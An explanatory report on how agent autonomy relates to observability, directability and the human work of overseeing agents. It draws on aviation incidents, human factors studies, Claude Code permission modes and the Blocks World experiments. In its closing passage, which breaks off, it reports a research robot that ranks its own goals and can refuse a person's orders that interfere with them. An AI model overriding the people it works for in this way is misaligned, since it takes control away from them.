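# Do more autonomous agents need more or less communication with people?

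## What do autonomy, observability, directability and interaction burden mean?

An agent is a machine that takes a series of actions towards a goal that a person has set. Agents include robots, the automation that flies an airliner, and software built around a language model, such as coding agents that write and edit programs. People build agents largely to save human effort, but researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have long doubted that an agent which can do more alone will need less attention from the person in charge. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) quotes Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who studied remotely operated underwater robots in 1978. They forecast that computers would take over some human functions, but that the need for interaction between people and computers would "increase, not diminish".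 Whether that forecast holds depends a good deal on what autonomy and interaction mean, which a small example helps to clarify.

### One upgrade, run three ways

Suppose a programmer maintains a billing service that uses an open-source library to handle dates. A new version of the library renames several functions and no longer guesses a time zone when a date lacks one. She asks a coding agent to install the new version, find and update every call to the library, and run the tests until they pass.

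She could have the agent stop before every command, so that she approves each package installation and reads and approves each file edit, perhaps forty times in all. She could instead have it read the code, write a plan and wait for her approval, then work without stopping. Or she could give the instruction, go to lunch and read a report when the agent has finished. A check-in is any point at which an agent stops or signals so that a person can answer, approve or redirect. A permission prompt is a narrow kind of check-in, where the person allows or refuses one specific action.

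Claude Code, the coding agent that Anthropic sells, has settings close to all three. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, a page of the product's documentation, Manual mode stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Plan mode normally blocks edits until the user approves a plan. In auto mode a second model, a classifier, reviews actions in the user's place, and the setting also nudges the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. (It can still stop: users can write rules that force a prompt.)

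### Two senses of autonomy

The same model, with the same skill, could do the upgrade in all three ways, and only its permissions would differ. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) separates two meanings of "autonomy". Self-sufficiency is how far an agent can do a task without help, and self-directedness is how far people allow it to act without outside control. NASA did not fully use its early Mars rovers' ability to act autonomously, because so much would have been lost if they failed. Instead, a sizeable team of engineers micromanaged them.

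Mismatches between an agent's skill and its freedom have names. Under-reliance is when the agent could handle the upgrade well but the programmer still approves each of forty commands. Over-trust is when the agent regularly misses places where the code calls the library, but she still leaves it unsupervised while she goes to lunch. Bradshaw and colleagues add that even when skill and freedom are both high and in balance, the people around the agent may not understand what it is doing.

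Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz (2021), in *Autonomy Reconsidered*, offer a way to put a number on something close to self-sufficiency. Take every course of events that an agent's algorithm can produce, from any starting state, within a time limit; this set is its behaviour potential, BP. The courses that pass through a goal state form its success potential, SP. Then

fulfilment = |SP| / |BP|

where the bars stand for the size of each set. A value of one means that the agent always succeeds without help. A thermostat with a strong enough air conditioner scores one at keeping a room cool, although it can do almost nothing else. For the coding agent, the ratio would be the share of possible starting conditions (tidy code, untidy code, missing tests) from which it completes the upgrade alone. But somebody has to say what counts as a goal state. If the programmer has not said which time zone old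 invoices should use, skill at editing code does not settle it.

Self-directedness also involves more than one kind of decision. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) separates planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) from execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run). A programmer who approves only a plan keeps most of the planning decisions and leaves the execution decisions to the agent. The two kinds can be hard to tell apart, though. Treating dates without a time zone as London time looks like a coding detail, but it determines what date a customer sees on an invoice.

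Some definitions of autonomy answer this report's question in advance. *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction* reports that its field has mostly defined autonomy as the degree to which a robot operates without continuous human supervision or intervention. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, similarly defines it as the extent to which developers design an agent to act without user involvement. These definitions suit their purposes, but under either one, a more autonomous agent involves people less by definition. If autonomy instead means self-sufficiency or self-directedness, it is an open question how much work, and what kind, is left for the people around an agent that can do more or is allowed to do more.

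### Seeing and steering

Christoffersen and Woods (2002) write in *How to make automated systems team players* that designers need to build observability and directability into an agent from the beginning. Observability means users can see what the agent is doing and what it will do next. Directability means users can redirect the agent fluently when they see a need to step in.

Frequent prompts do not guarantee observability or directability. The programmer who approves every command sees each edit, but can learn little from a request to change line 212 of the invoice module about whether the agent has understood the time-zone problem or what it plans to do in the other thirty files. For the programmer at lunch, observability depends on whether the agent keeps a running record she can understand on her phone, and directability depends on whether a message she sends halfway through changes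 what it does.

An agent can be observable without being directable. At the highest of the five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, users can read activity logs but cannot give input or change the agent's course, and their only control is an emergency off-switch. An agent can also be directable without being observable, if it obeys any new order at once but gives no sign of what it was doing before.

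In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) apply both properties to people as well as agents. The agent must also be able to observe the person, for instance to notice that the programmer has begun editing the same file. They add predictability, which means that others can count on an agent's actions when they plan their own. They also warn that too much information can be as big a problem as too little, so designers should aim for the amount that the people and the task require.

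Observability should prevent opacity. *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2012) describes opacity as team members' inability to stay aware enough of one another's state and actions to work well together. In this report, it means a person's lack of awareness of what an agent is doing and will do next. Opacity describes the person's situation, so it can remain even when the system is observable. If the programmer never opens an excellent log, the upgrade is as opaque to her as if there were no log.

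Even when the agent does the job well, the programmer needs to know about its work because her work and the agent's still depend on each other. This is called interdependence. *Coactive Design* divides these dependencies into hard and soft. A hard dependency is necessary for the work. For example, only she can supply the password the agent needs for a private package store. A soft dependency is a chance to do better, as when she mentions that a colleague is about to delete half the invoice module, or the agent reports that the tests now take twice as long. Getting help also creates new dependencies. A blind person who relies on a guide dog to navigate has to control where the dog leads. Likewise, once an agent has rewritten the billing code, the programmer has to learn what changed before she can maintain it. The substitution myth is the mistaken belief that a machine can take over a task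 and leave the rest of the work unchanged.

### The parts of interaction burden

Interaction burden is the human time and attention that an agent takes up, from the first instruction to the last repair. It includes other people's time, such as the night a colleague spends fixing invoices if the upgrade puts the wrong dates on them.

Researchers have divided this work in several ways, but *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) finds that existing frameworks give limited guidance on supervising delegated work. For coding agents, the most useful starting point is *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), which distinguishes four forms of oversight by developers: setting instructions and limits before the agent starts, planning jointly with it, monitoring it in real time, and reviewing and correcting its output afterwards. Dividing the work further, into seven parts, makes it easier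 to see where effort goes when a check-in is removed. The entries below sketch the likely pattern in the library upgrade and are not measurements.

| Part of the burden | Agent asks before every command | Agent asks only about its plan | Agent reports when finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructing | A sentence is enough to begin | A sentence, then changes to the plan | Everything that matters must go in at the start |
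| Monitoring | Comes with the prompts | Optional after approval | Optional, and easy to skip |
| Answering questions | Throughout the run | Mostly before the first edit | None; the agent guesses |
| Approving | About forty times | Once | Never |
| Correcting | One edit at a time | Cheap in the plan, dearer later | After all the edits |
| Reviewing the result | She has already read most of it | The whole change, against a plan she knows | The whole change, cold |
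| Repairing damage | Least likely, if she reads the prompts | Likeliest where the plan was silent | Likeliest where the instruction was silent |

How much monitoring an agent needs depends partly on its neglect time, which is how long it can run unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Whether people read the prompts also matters, because those who face many requests may scrutinise each one less (approval fatigue).

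Removing one part of the burden can enlarge another. For example, if the agent raises the time-zone choice in a plan, the programmer can settle it in one sentence. If the agent guesses wrong at the start and nobody notices, it edits thirty files based on that guess, and correcting the mistake takes a long review and a second run. If the review also misses the mistake, the invoices will be wrong.

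Anthropic's documentation describes one such transfer. A setting called acceptEdits lets Claude Code change files without asking, and Anthropic recommends it to users who would rather review the changes afterwards than approve each one. This can help, since thirty related edits are often easier to judge together than one by one. But it saves effort overall only if the extra reviewing, correcting and repairing take less effort than the approvals they replace. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) describes users' current ways of verifying agents' output as tedious and manual, and unit tests (small automatic checks of code) as a poor fit for many tasks and many users.

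### What "more communication" can mean

"More communication" can mean more messages between the person and the agent, more time that people spend on the exchange, or more information that people can look up, whether or not they do.

These can vary independently. Forty prompts at ten seconds each take the programmer less than seven minutes, while a plan that needs fifteen minutes of careful reading arrives as one message. A complete, searchable record of the upgrade adds a lot of information but no messages, and it takes none of her time until she opens it. If it contains ten thousand lines of test output, reading it may then take her the afternoon.

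Whether more autonomous agents need more or less communication therefore depends on which of these is meant. An agent with more self-directedness will usually send fewer requests for approval, almost by definition. Whether it takes less human time is an empirical question, and depends on how much reviewing and repairing increase. Bradshaw and colleagues hold that the need for available information is greatest where machines are most capable and most free, because the people working with them have to predict and understand actions they did not choose. David Woods, one of the article's co-authors, calls machines that fail to provide this information "strong silent automation".

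### Why one scale of levels misleads

Many discussions skip these distinctions and place an agent on a single scale of autonomy. The best-known scale condenses Sheridan and Verplank's work into ten levels. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 7, it acts and then always informs the human. At level 8 it informs the human only if asked, at level 9 only if it decides to, and at level 10 it ignores the human. The computer acts on its own at every level from 7 up, and these levels differ mostly in how much it tells the human. So anyone who calls an agent "higher" on this part of the scale has assumed that it communicates less.

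The upgrade that stops only for its plan is at about level 5 for the plan and level 7 for the edits, so no single level describes it. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, made a similar point in a 2012 report that Bradshaw and colleagues quote at length. It said that a mission consists of many changing functions, and that people and computers can divide each one differently at a given moment. It advised the department to abandon its debate over definitions of levels. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* adds that a machine at a middle level may be able to do the entire task, which makes it fully autonomous in the sense of self-sufficiency, but have no self-directedness because it acts only on human direction.

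*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* does better by ranking the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer, and treating capability separately. The essay places the richest and most frequent communication at the second level, where user and agent work side by side, so communication does not simply fall as autonomy rises. The top level removes both the agent's need to ask and the user's means to redirect it. An agent that rarely asks but accepts a change of course at any moment therefore fits none of the five levels neatly. Claude Code in auto mode comes close to being such an agent, since the user can tighten a running session's permissions at any time.

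## Why would giving work to a machine create new coordination work?

Engineers long decided what to automate by listing what people and machines each do better, then giving each task to the better performer. Human factors researchers nicknamed these MABA-MABA lists, for "men are better at, machines are better at". *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (Dekker and Woods, 2002) argues that better lists would not help, because they treat automation as a matter of who does how much, while its real effects are on the kind of work people do. People have to adapt their skills and routines to the machine, and no task list includes this work.

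The substitution myth underlies the lists. *Substitution Myth*, an educational page from Robotics Through Science Fiction, credits the term to Woods and fellow cognitive scientist Erik Hollnagel, though arguments against the myth predate the term.

### The argument in steps

When the programmer with the billing service updates the date library by hand, nobody has to brief her and she needs no report on her own progress. She knows which files she has finished and what she will do next, and she can stop the moment something looks odd. All of this comes free with doing the job. After she hands the job to a coding agent, she has to do several things on purpose:

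1. She must instruct the agent, which means putting into words choices she would otherwise have made as she went along.
2. She must find out what state the work is in.
3. She must anticipate what the agent will do next, so that her own work and her colleagues' work fits around it.
4. She must be able to intervene, and to judge when she should.

None of these duties existed while she did the work herself, and the agent's skill at editing code does not remove them. If the agent has no readable record, no stated plan and no good way to interrupt it, she can neglect most of them until the upgrade goes wrong. Then she has to deal with them all at once, reconstructing what the agent did, guessing why, and undoing it while customers complain about their invoices.

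*Detecting Occurrences of the "Substitution Myth"*, a paper for systems engineers, reduces the argument to the rule that moving work to a machine creates the work of making sure the machine does it properly. Its template for engineering models requires a designer who replaces a person with a machine in a diagram to also show who supervises the machine.

The new duties can still take less time than the old task. A person who buys a washing machine has to load it, choose a programme and clean its filter, but this takes far less time than washing clothes by hand.

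Bradshaw and colleagues give a separate reason why the programmer's days may not get shorter: the law of stretched systems, which they take from Woods and Hollnagel. When new technology makes a system more efficient, the people who run it use the gain to do more, or to do it faster. If the agent halves the time an upgrade takes, her employer may ask for twice as many upgrades. The law is about how organisations use efficiency gains, so it could hold even for an agent that needed no coordination.

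### What automation leaves for the operator

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), explains why the duties arise at bad moments. It is mainly about people who run industrial process plants. Bainbridge observed that designers who consider operators unreliable try to get rid of them, but still leave them every task the designers could not work out how to automate. These tasks can be an arbitrary collection, and they usually include watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

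Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments which found that even highly motivated people cannot effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can monitor the machine instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Managers can make operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

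Taking over is harder still. Control skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may no longer be skilled at control. The operator also needs a picture of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants would sometimes arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to form one. An operator who has to take over from a failing automatic system doesn't have that time to prepare. Something has probably gone wrong with the process itself too, so taking over requires more skill than an ordinary shift.

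More checking does not easily solve the problem. In one study that Bainbridge describes, a computer aid made the whole system perform worse because the operators kept making the decisions themselves and had to check the computer's as well. She also concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators so rarely have to step in. Some of the human work then moves from the working shift to the simulator, so counting only prompts and messages would miss it.

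### Norman's case for feedback

In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), the cognitive scientist Donald Norman thought that machines did the routine work well but gave too little feedback to the people responsible for the whole task. He disagreed with critics at the time who complained that aviation had too much automation.

One of his cases comes from a flight crew's report to NASA. Fuel was streaming from one wing of a three-engine airliner soon after it levelled off at 35,000 feet. As that side grew lighter, the autopilot kept the aircraft level by turning the control wheel further, and none of the three crew members noticed. They found the leak because the second officer remarked that a tank he was not drawing from was getting emptier. By then the aircraft was about 2,000 pounds out of balance.

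The wheel had been in front of them the whole time. Norman later took part in an informal re-run of the incident in a NASA simulator, and the second officer missed the wheel again, even though he had read the accident report. So a machine can display the right information in a form that people miss when they are busy with other things. A coding agent's ten-thousand-line log can be missed in the same way.

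Norman then imagines that the captain had handed the controls to the first officer instead of the autopilot. The first officer would probably have said something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more". That remark would take a few seconds and require no decision from anyone, but it would be enough to make the captain look around.

Norman uses the 1979 crash of a commuter flight on Cape Cod, with a human pilot flying, to show that silence causes harm with or without automation. The captain, who was also president of the airline, hardly ever answered his first officer's callouts, so his silence seemed normal when he became incapacitated during the approach. In an earlier United Airlines simulator study, captains secretly feigned incapacity on approach, and a quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground.

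Norman argues that designers left the feedback out because the automation does not need it. A designer asked to build a device that holds an aircraft level has finished once the device does that. Adding alarms afterwards did not solve the problem, because single-threshold alarms multiplied, went off unreliably and annoyed people. Norman admitted that nobody yet knew how to build a machine that kept people informed as naturally as a good crew does by talking. This is less of an obstacle for language-model agents, which can easily write a sentence such as "I have now had to work around this test four times", but getting them to write it when it matters, and to stay quiet otherwise, is a different problem.

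### Machines as team members

Norman's comparison with a talkative first officer became a research programme. Christoffersen and Woods, who called for observability and directability, also argued that many combinations of people and machines work only because the people are resourceful enough to cope with uncommunicative equipment, which reverses the usual story about "human error". *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* likewise treats trouble in cockpits as a breakdown in coordination, not simply as pilot error or too much automation.

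*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) describes good coordination as a tacit agreement that takes effort from everyone involved. People who work together undertake to signal what they are doing, to be predictable, to accept redirection, and to say so if they are about to drop out. This takes time and energy, so they also owe it to one another to keep the effort down. The paper therefore doesn't recommend constant communication. It warns that an alarm with a fixed threshold tends to go off either too early, so that the agent interrupts too much, or too late for the crew to prepare.

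Klein and colleagues also explain why a more capable agent might need to be more open about its work. People readily trust simple machines whose behaviour they can predict. An agent that adapts to circumstances is more useful, but it is also harder to work with, because it has more possible next moves and its users have less basis for guessing which one it will make.

Bradshaw and colleagues apply this reasoning to "autonomous systems" in rebutting two of their seven myths. The fifth myth is that fully autonomous machines don't need to collaborate with people. They compare such a machine to a colleague who can do every task alone but cannot coordinate with anyone, which would be a serious nuisance in a fast-moving team. The sixth myth is that machines simply substitute for human ability or multiply it. A household robot may do many chores by itself, but somebody now has to set its goals,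 monitor its progress and control it. Their table, drawn from earlier work by Woods and others, compares what buyers of automation expect with what they get. Buyers expect the machine to free people's attention, but it gives people more to keep track of. They also expect people to need the same feedback as before, but people's new roles require new kinds of feedback.

Bradshaw and colleagues also criticise a US Navy programme based on the belief that more autonomous machines would let large ships sail with smaller crews. They call the belief shortsighted but give no figures on how the smaller crews fared, so their objection rests on the general argument and experience elsewhere.

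### Strong, silent and wrong

Woods's phrase "strong silent automation" describes systems that are strong, meaning they have the authority to act on their own, and silent, meaning they give people little sign of what they are doing or will do next. *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024), an article by Dekker and Woods in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, adds a third property, the system's inability to detect when its model of the world no longer matches the world. The system then takes actions that would be right if its model were accurate.

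Their main example is the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down if it pitched up too far. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measures the angle at which the wing meets the air. On a Lion Air flight in 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in 2019, that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS forced the nose down even though the aircraft was flying normally. The software could switch itself off after ten seconds, but it started again five seconds later while the false reading lasted. The two crashes killed 346 people.

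The Lion Air pilots did not know that MCAS existed, because neither their manuals nor their training mentioned it. The alert that should have warned of disagreeing sensors did not work on about 80% of the worldwide fleet. MCAS was also hard to override, because it moved the horizontal stabiliser, a control surface on the tail, faster than pilots could counter with the switches on their control column. By the time of the second crash, crews had instructions to turn off the electric trim, which drives the stabiliser, and move the stabiliser with a hand wheel instead. In a fast dive, the air pressed on the tail too hard for the wheel to work. The pilots' only remaining option was to turn the electric trim back on, which also restarted MCAS.

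The case fits the argument closely. The crews had to work out the system's state, predict its next move and redirect it, all within minutes and with almost no support. But it is an imperfect test of whether *more autonomy* calls for more communication. MCAS had a great deal of self-directedness but little self-sufficiency, since it did only one narrow task and did it badly when its sensor failed. A second sensor might have prevented both crashes even if the pilots had been told nothing more. Dekker and Woods anticipate this objection and answer that engineers always find a specific fix after an accident, but the same combination of authority, silence and bad input keeps appearing in new systems.

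### Woods on AI agents

In a December 2025 talk, *Risks Out-of-Control When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, Woods applied this history to AI. According to the slides, he expects software agents to misbehave as people delegate more authority to them, and the consequences to grow as the agents become more capable. He thinks current practice is heading towards "safety and systems engineering malpractice".

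His evidence comes largely from a 2025 study by Rayo and colleagues, who re-analysed eighteen aviation incidents and accidents and traced how the automation helped or hindered. They found that one automated system can hide the misbehaviour of another. A system that compensates for a fault elsewhere can also put the aircraft into an unusual state that is even harder for the crew to recover from. And people who monitor automation that is itself monitoring automation need new kinds of observability. Claude Code's auto mode has this layered structure because a classifier monitors the agent, so a user who wants to know whether a run is safe has to understand both.

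Woods proposes "What's Next" diagrams, which would show people what each agent in a group is about to do, given what else is happening. So far there are only custom examples of these diagrams, and no tools for producing them at scale. His slides also report a study in which explanations from an AI system did not improve the joint performance of people and machine. Giving people more information does not automatically improve observability, even when the information is meant to help.

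Lessons from cockpits may apply only partly to other kinds of automation. Rayo and colleagues selected flights on which something went wrong, so their study can show how coordination fails, but not how often it fails or how many failures the same automation prevented. Norman noted that accident rates fell as automation spread. An airliner cannot stop in mid-air, whereas a programmer can usually halt a coding agent and think. Bainbridge similarly argued that an industrial plant should shut itself down where doing so is simple and cheap, and that the hard problems arise where somebody has to keep the process stable. An agent that edits files on a test copy is like a plant that is easy to shut down, while one that sends live invoices is closer to the aircraft.

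### A weak claim and a strong claim

This literature makes two claims that are easy to confuse. The weaker one is that automation changes people's work rather than only reducing it. Dekker and Woods argue this about function allocation, and Lützhöft and Dekker (2002) argue it about ships in *On Your Watch*, using the grounding of the *Royal Majesty*. The claim is well supported, but designers cannot work out from it what to build.

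The strong claim is that each gain in autonomy requires a gain in observability and directability. *Automation Links* (2025), a reader's notes on one of Woods's papers, states the observability half bluntly: "Any increase of autonomy requires an increase of observability and feedback". It emphasizes feedback about what the machine intends to do next. A plausible explanation is that a programmer who approves every edit gets a rough idea of the work in the process. When the agent makes thirty edits alone, she no longer learns about the work this way, and there are more decisions she did not make, so she needs another way to keep track of it.

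Neither claim implies that people and agents must exchange more messages. The first officer's remark about the fuel imbalance would have been one message on a long flight. In the billing upgrade, the agent could replace forty permission prompts with a short plan, a running summary, one note that it has treated dates without a time zone as London time, and a working stop button. The programmer would receive far fewer messages and know more. Coactive design, developed by Johnson and colleagues, is a method for creating this kind of arrangement. Shneiderman (2020) similarly argues in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* that good design can combine high levels of automation with high levels of human control.

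### Machines that nobody needs to watch

The strong claim does not hold everywhere, because many machines that act alone for long periods do not need elaborate ways to keep people informed. A thermostat switches the heating on and off for years with only a dial and a temperature reading, and most households give it no thought.

Bradshaw and colleagues argue that even the simplest machine can seem autonomous if its task and surroundings are constrained enough. Their example is an ordinary home thermostat, which would not work as an outdoor sensor in an Antarctic winter. Its independence depends on the device, the job and the house together.

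NASA designed its Remote Agent software to direct unmanned spacecraft on distant planetary missions, where a signal takes so long to travel to Earth and back that a controller could not respond to an urgent problem in time. Engineers gave the software more autonomy because directability was poor, which is nearly the reverse of the strong claim. Bradshaw and colleagues accept that such missions need a machine that can act without people, but they think later researchers drew the wrong lesson and pursued complete independence for its own sake. They point out that the most demanding deployments, including NASA's rovers, underwater vehicles and disaster-inspection robots, have nearly all had human experts in crucial roles.

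They also concede that minimising human involvement makes sense for some jobs in industrial manufacturing. A factory can fix the parts, positions and sequence in advance, so little happens that the designers did not expect. Even there, the weak claim holds. According to Robotics Through Science Fiction, firms often budget for a robot's purchase price but overlook hidden costs, including extra maintenance and changes to the flow of work. But these are costs of owning the robot, and they do not show that each new robot must report more than the last.

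The reply about constrained settings needs a test of "constrained" that people can apply beforehand. If the word just means "whatever setting the machine can handle alone", no example could count against the strong claim. Three things seem to matter: how often conditions differ from what the designers assumed, how much harm the machine can do before someone stops it, and how many other people's work depends on what it does in the meantime. All three are low for a home thermostat but not for the billing upgrade, where old code often behaves unexpectedly, wrong invoices reach customers, and colleagues are editing the same files.

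Bainbridge points out that some failures in a nuclear reactor develop within seconds, too fast for any operator to respond. Better directability would not help, because the operator has no time to direct the automation. Only a reliable automatic response can protect against such failures, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process.

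Norman and Bradshaw's group also disagree, at least on the surface, about when the need for information is greatest. Bradshaw and colleagues think it is greatest with the most capable machines. Norman's view implies that it peaks with partly capable machines and falls as they approach perfection. He wrote that equipment that never failed and could handle every situation would need neither an operator nor feedback. In a later essay on self-driving cars, he restated his view that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there", because people come to rely on it and stop paying attention.

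Norman seems to have in mind the information a person needs to rescue a failing machine, and a more reliable machine needs rescue less often. Bradshaw and colleagues seem to have in mind also the information people need to do their own work alongside the machine. Greater reliability hardly reduces that need, because people's work and the machine's would depend on each other even if the machine never failed.

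The strong claim is therefore most plausible for agents that still make mistakes in open settings, or whose work other people have to build on. If the claim is right, giving these agents more autonomy without changing how they communicate should at some point stop helping the team, and may make the team perform worse. The Blocks World for Teams experiment tested this prediction by having people work with simulated robots.

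## What happens when an agent gains autonomy but communicates no better?

In the computer game Blocks World for Teams, players collect coloured blocks from nine rooms and deliver them to a drop-off area in a set order. Johnson and colleagues paired each of 24 students at Delft University of Technology with a software agent. The student controlled one figure and gave commands to the agent, which controlled another. Neither player could see the other, and each saw only the blocks in its current room, so the student could not see whether the agent had already picked up the red block, for example.

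The researchers gave the agent more autonomy in steps and kept its communication the same. It never made a mistake, and it searched for blocks the way most human players did. It reported when it had finished a task, and nothing else. It did not mention which rooms it had searched or what it had seen there. Every student played once with each of four versions:

1. The student ordered each basic action, such as going to a room, entering it or picking up a block.
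2. One command covered several actions, such as going to a room and entering it, but the student still made all the decisions.
3. The student named a colour to find or deliver, and the agent chose which rooms to search.
4. The student told the agent to achieve the goal, and the agent decided everything else, including which colour to fetch.

The fully autonomous version could finish the whole job alone, however long the student ignored it.

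### Less work and less awareness

Afterwards the students ranked the four versions by how demanding each had been to work with. The more autonomous the agent was, the less demanding they found it and the fewer commands they gave it. The differences in the burden rankings were statistically significant, with a test statistic of 34.2 against a threshold of 7.8.

The students also ranked how aware they had been of what the agent was doing and would do next. Awareness fell as autonomy rose, with a test value of 49.7. Because rankings give only an order, neither result shows how much effort the students saved or how much awareness they lost. But both directions are clear, and Johnson and colleagues had predicted them.

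They had also predicted that the loss of awareness would eventually cancel out the effort saved, so the most autonomous agent would not produce the best team. The evidence for this is more mixed.

Average completion times improved at first and then worsened with the fully autonomous agent, as predicted, but the differences among the four versions were not statistically significant (p = 0.20). Johnson and colleagues think the game was too variable to show an effect. Times differed by roughly 160 seconds from run to run, while a coordination error might waste 30 seconds.

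They also note that the fully autonomous agent did not give the fastest run for 20 of the 24 students (83%). This is weaker evidence against autonomy than it seems, because if all four versions were equally fast, we would still expect one of the other three to be fastest for 18 students (75%) by chance.

The errors are better evidence. The student and the fully autonomous agent sometimes carried blocks of the same colour at once, which wasted a trip because each goal needed a colour only once. This hardly ever happened with the other versions. The fully autonomous agent also blocked the student from entering a room far more often than the others did. Students lost ten boxes in total, five with the fully autonomous agent and three with the agent that needed an order for every action. Johnson and colleagues attribute the three to workload. They attribute the five to opacity, because students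 ranked the fully autonomous version the least demanding. Ten boxes is a very small sample, though.

Some of these errors resulted from the game's design. Only the fully autonomous agent could choose a colour for itself, so only it was likely to choose the one the student was already carrying. But the errors also illustrate how opacity arises. With the other versions, the student knew what the agent was fetching because she had just given the command. With full autonomy, she no longer gave that command and had no replacement for the information it provided.

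When Johnson and colleagues asked which team had performed best, 63% of students chose the version they directed colour by colour and 17% chose the fully autonomous one. Students also significantly preferred the colour-by-colour version as a partner for another game. One gave the reason as "automatic, but still have control". Another praised its low burden, even though the fully autonomous agent had required less of students. Johnson and colleagues suggest that giving commands may not be the only kind of burden. Having to guess where the agent has gone could be another.

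A more autonomous agent also spent much less time idle, because it did not have to wait for orders. Yet its team entered about as many rooms, delivered about as many boxes and finished no faster. How long an agent can work without pausing is therefore a poor guide to how much its team gets done.

### What the design cannot show

Nobody played with a fully autonomous agent that announced which block it was fetching. Because communication stayed the same throughout, the experiment shows what happened without better communication but cannot show that better communication would have prevented the errors.

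Full autonomy also reduced the student's control. Johnson and colleagues limited each version to its highest-level commands, to stop students from micromanaging a capable agent. A student working with the fully autonomous agent therefore could not tell it to leave the red block to her, even if she guessed what it was about to do. The errors could have come from poor observability, poor directability or both.

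The task was also small. A run took ten to fifteen minutes, mistakes had minor consequences, and the players were students in a simulation. Johnson and colleagues expect the results to generalise because of research on human teamwork and their own field exercises with robots, but they had not yet shown this. Their experiment gives good evidence that more autonomy produces more opacity when communication stays the same, but weaker evidence that the team then performs worse.

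### What people share without being asked

*RT4T*, a 2015 workshop paper by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, describes a second experiment with the same game. Twelve people played in teams of two to eight and could talk freely. The players made more attempts to coordinate when the blocks had to go in a more complicated order, which made each player's work depend more on the others'.

About 60% of their communication concerned soft dependencies, where help is useful but not required. For example, they told each other where they had seen particular colours or announced that they had just picked up a block. They talked mostly about where blocks were and who should do what on easier orderings, and about their progress on harder ones.

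The fully autonomous agent in the first experiment provided almost none of this. It announced when it had finished a task, which helps a little, but by then its partner might already have fetched the same colour. A player who says "I've got red" when picking it up prevents the wasted trip and doesn't need an answer.

This evidence is weaker than it may look. The paper devotes only a few paragraphs to the experiment and mentions no agent among the players. It also does not test whether teams that shared more did better, which matters because people often talk about things that don't help them finish a task. Still, the experiment suggests what people want to know from a teammate, which is a reasonable starting point for deciding what an agent should report.

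### Understanding a distant robot

*Autonomy and Common Ground in Human-Robot Interaction* (Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen, 2007) reports observations, made outside the laboratory, of people working with a remote robotic explorer. The researchers studied how different types and levels of autonomy affected "common ground", an accurate shared understanding of the robot's surroundings, plans and actions. They found differences in how users reached that understanding, and examined why it is hard to maintain with a highly autonomous robot. Johnson and colleagues cite the study as evidence that a lack of transparency is a real problem for people who work with robots.

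People can misunderstand a robot's surroundings, plans or actions, and the most likely kind of misunderstanding can change as the robot gains autonomy. Someone who drives a rover one move at a time knows the plan because she made it, so her likely mistake is about the surroundings, such as a rock that the camera does not show. If she gives the rover a destination and it chooses the route, she may instead misunderstand why it stopped or took a detour. A better camera would help with the rock, but she would need some account of the rover's choices to understand the detour. More autonomy can therefore create a new need for communication even as it removes the need to direct each move.

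*Using a Robot Proxy to Create Common Ground in Exploration Tasks* (Stubbs, Wettergreen and Nourbakhsh, 2008) later tested a change in communication directly. It gave users a "robot proxy" that responded to their plans before the robot carried them out, when the plans were still easy to change. Users of the proxy did better and worked more efficiently on an exploration task. They also understood the robot's capabilities more accurately and felt more strongly that they were collaborating with it. This experiment comes closer to testing the remedy than the Blocks World experiment did, and the result is encouraging.

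The amount of communication that helps may depend on the task. In simulations for his doctoral thesis, *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, Verhagen (2026) found that the effects of an agent's disclosures and explanations varied with how much the person and the agent depended on each other. His work on morally sensitive situations suggests that people preferred being more involved to giving the agent more autonomy. They also took on more moral responsibility when the agent explained the possible consequences of a decision. People may want to be consulted on such decisions even when the agent could make them competently and save them the effort.

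### A robot that took over and explained itself

More autonomy can also help a team a good deal. Schermerhorn and Scheutz, in *Dynamic Robot Autonomy* (2009), asked ten students to imagine exploring a planet with a robot. The students had to find boxes that stood for rocks and "measure" them by solving two-digit multiplication problems on paper. The robot had to find a spot with a strong enough signal and transmit the results within four minutes. Each student did three runs with a robot that only followed orders and three with a robot that could act on its own.

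The autonomous robot ranked its goals by multiplying each goal's importance by its urgency. Urgency rose with the clock:

urgency = lowest urgency + (highest urgency − lowest urgency) × time elapsed / time allowed

The urgency of obeying the student stayed constant, while the urgency of finding a signal and of transmitting rose from zero. The researchers set the values so that, if the student had not yet told it to, the robot would start looking for a signal after 150 seconds and transmitting after 195 seconds. From then on, it could refuse an order that interfered with these tasks.

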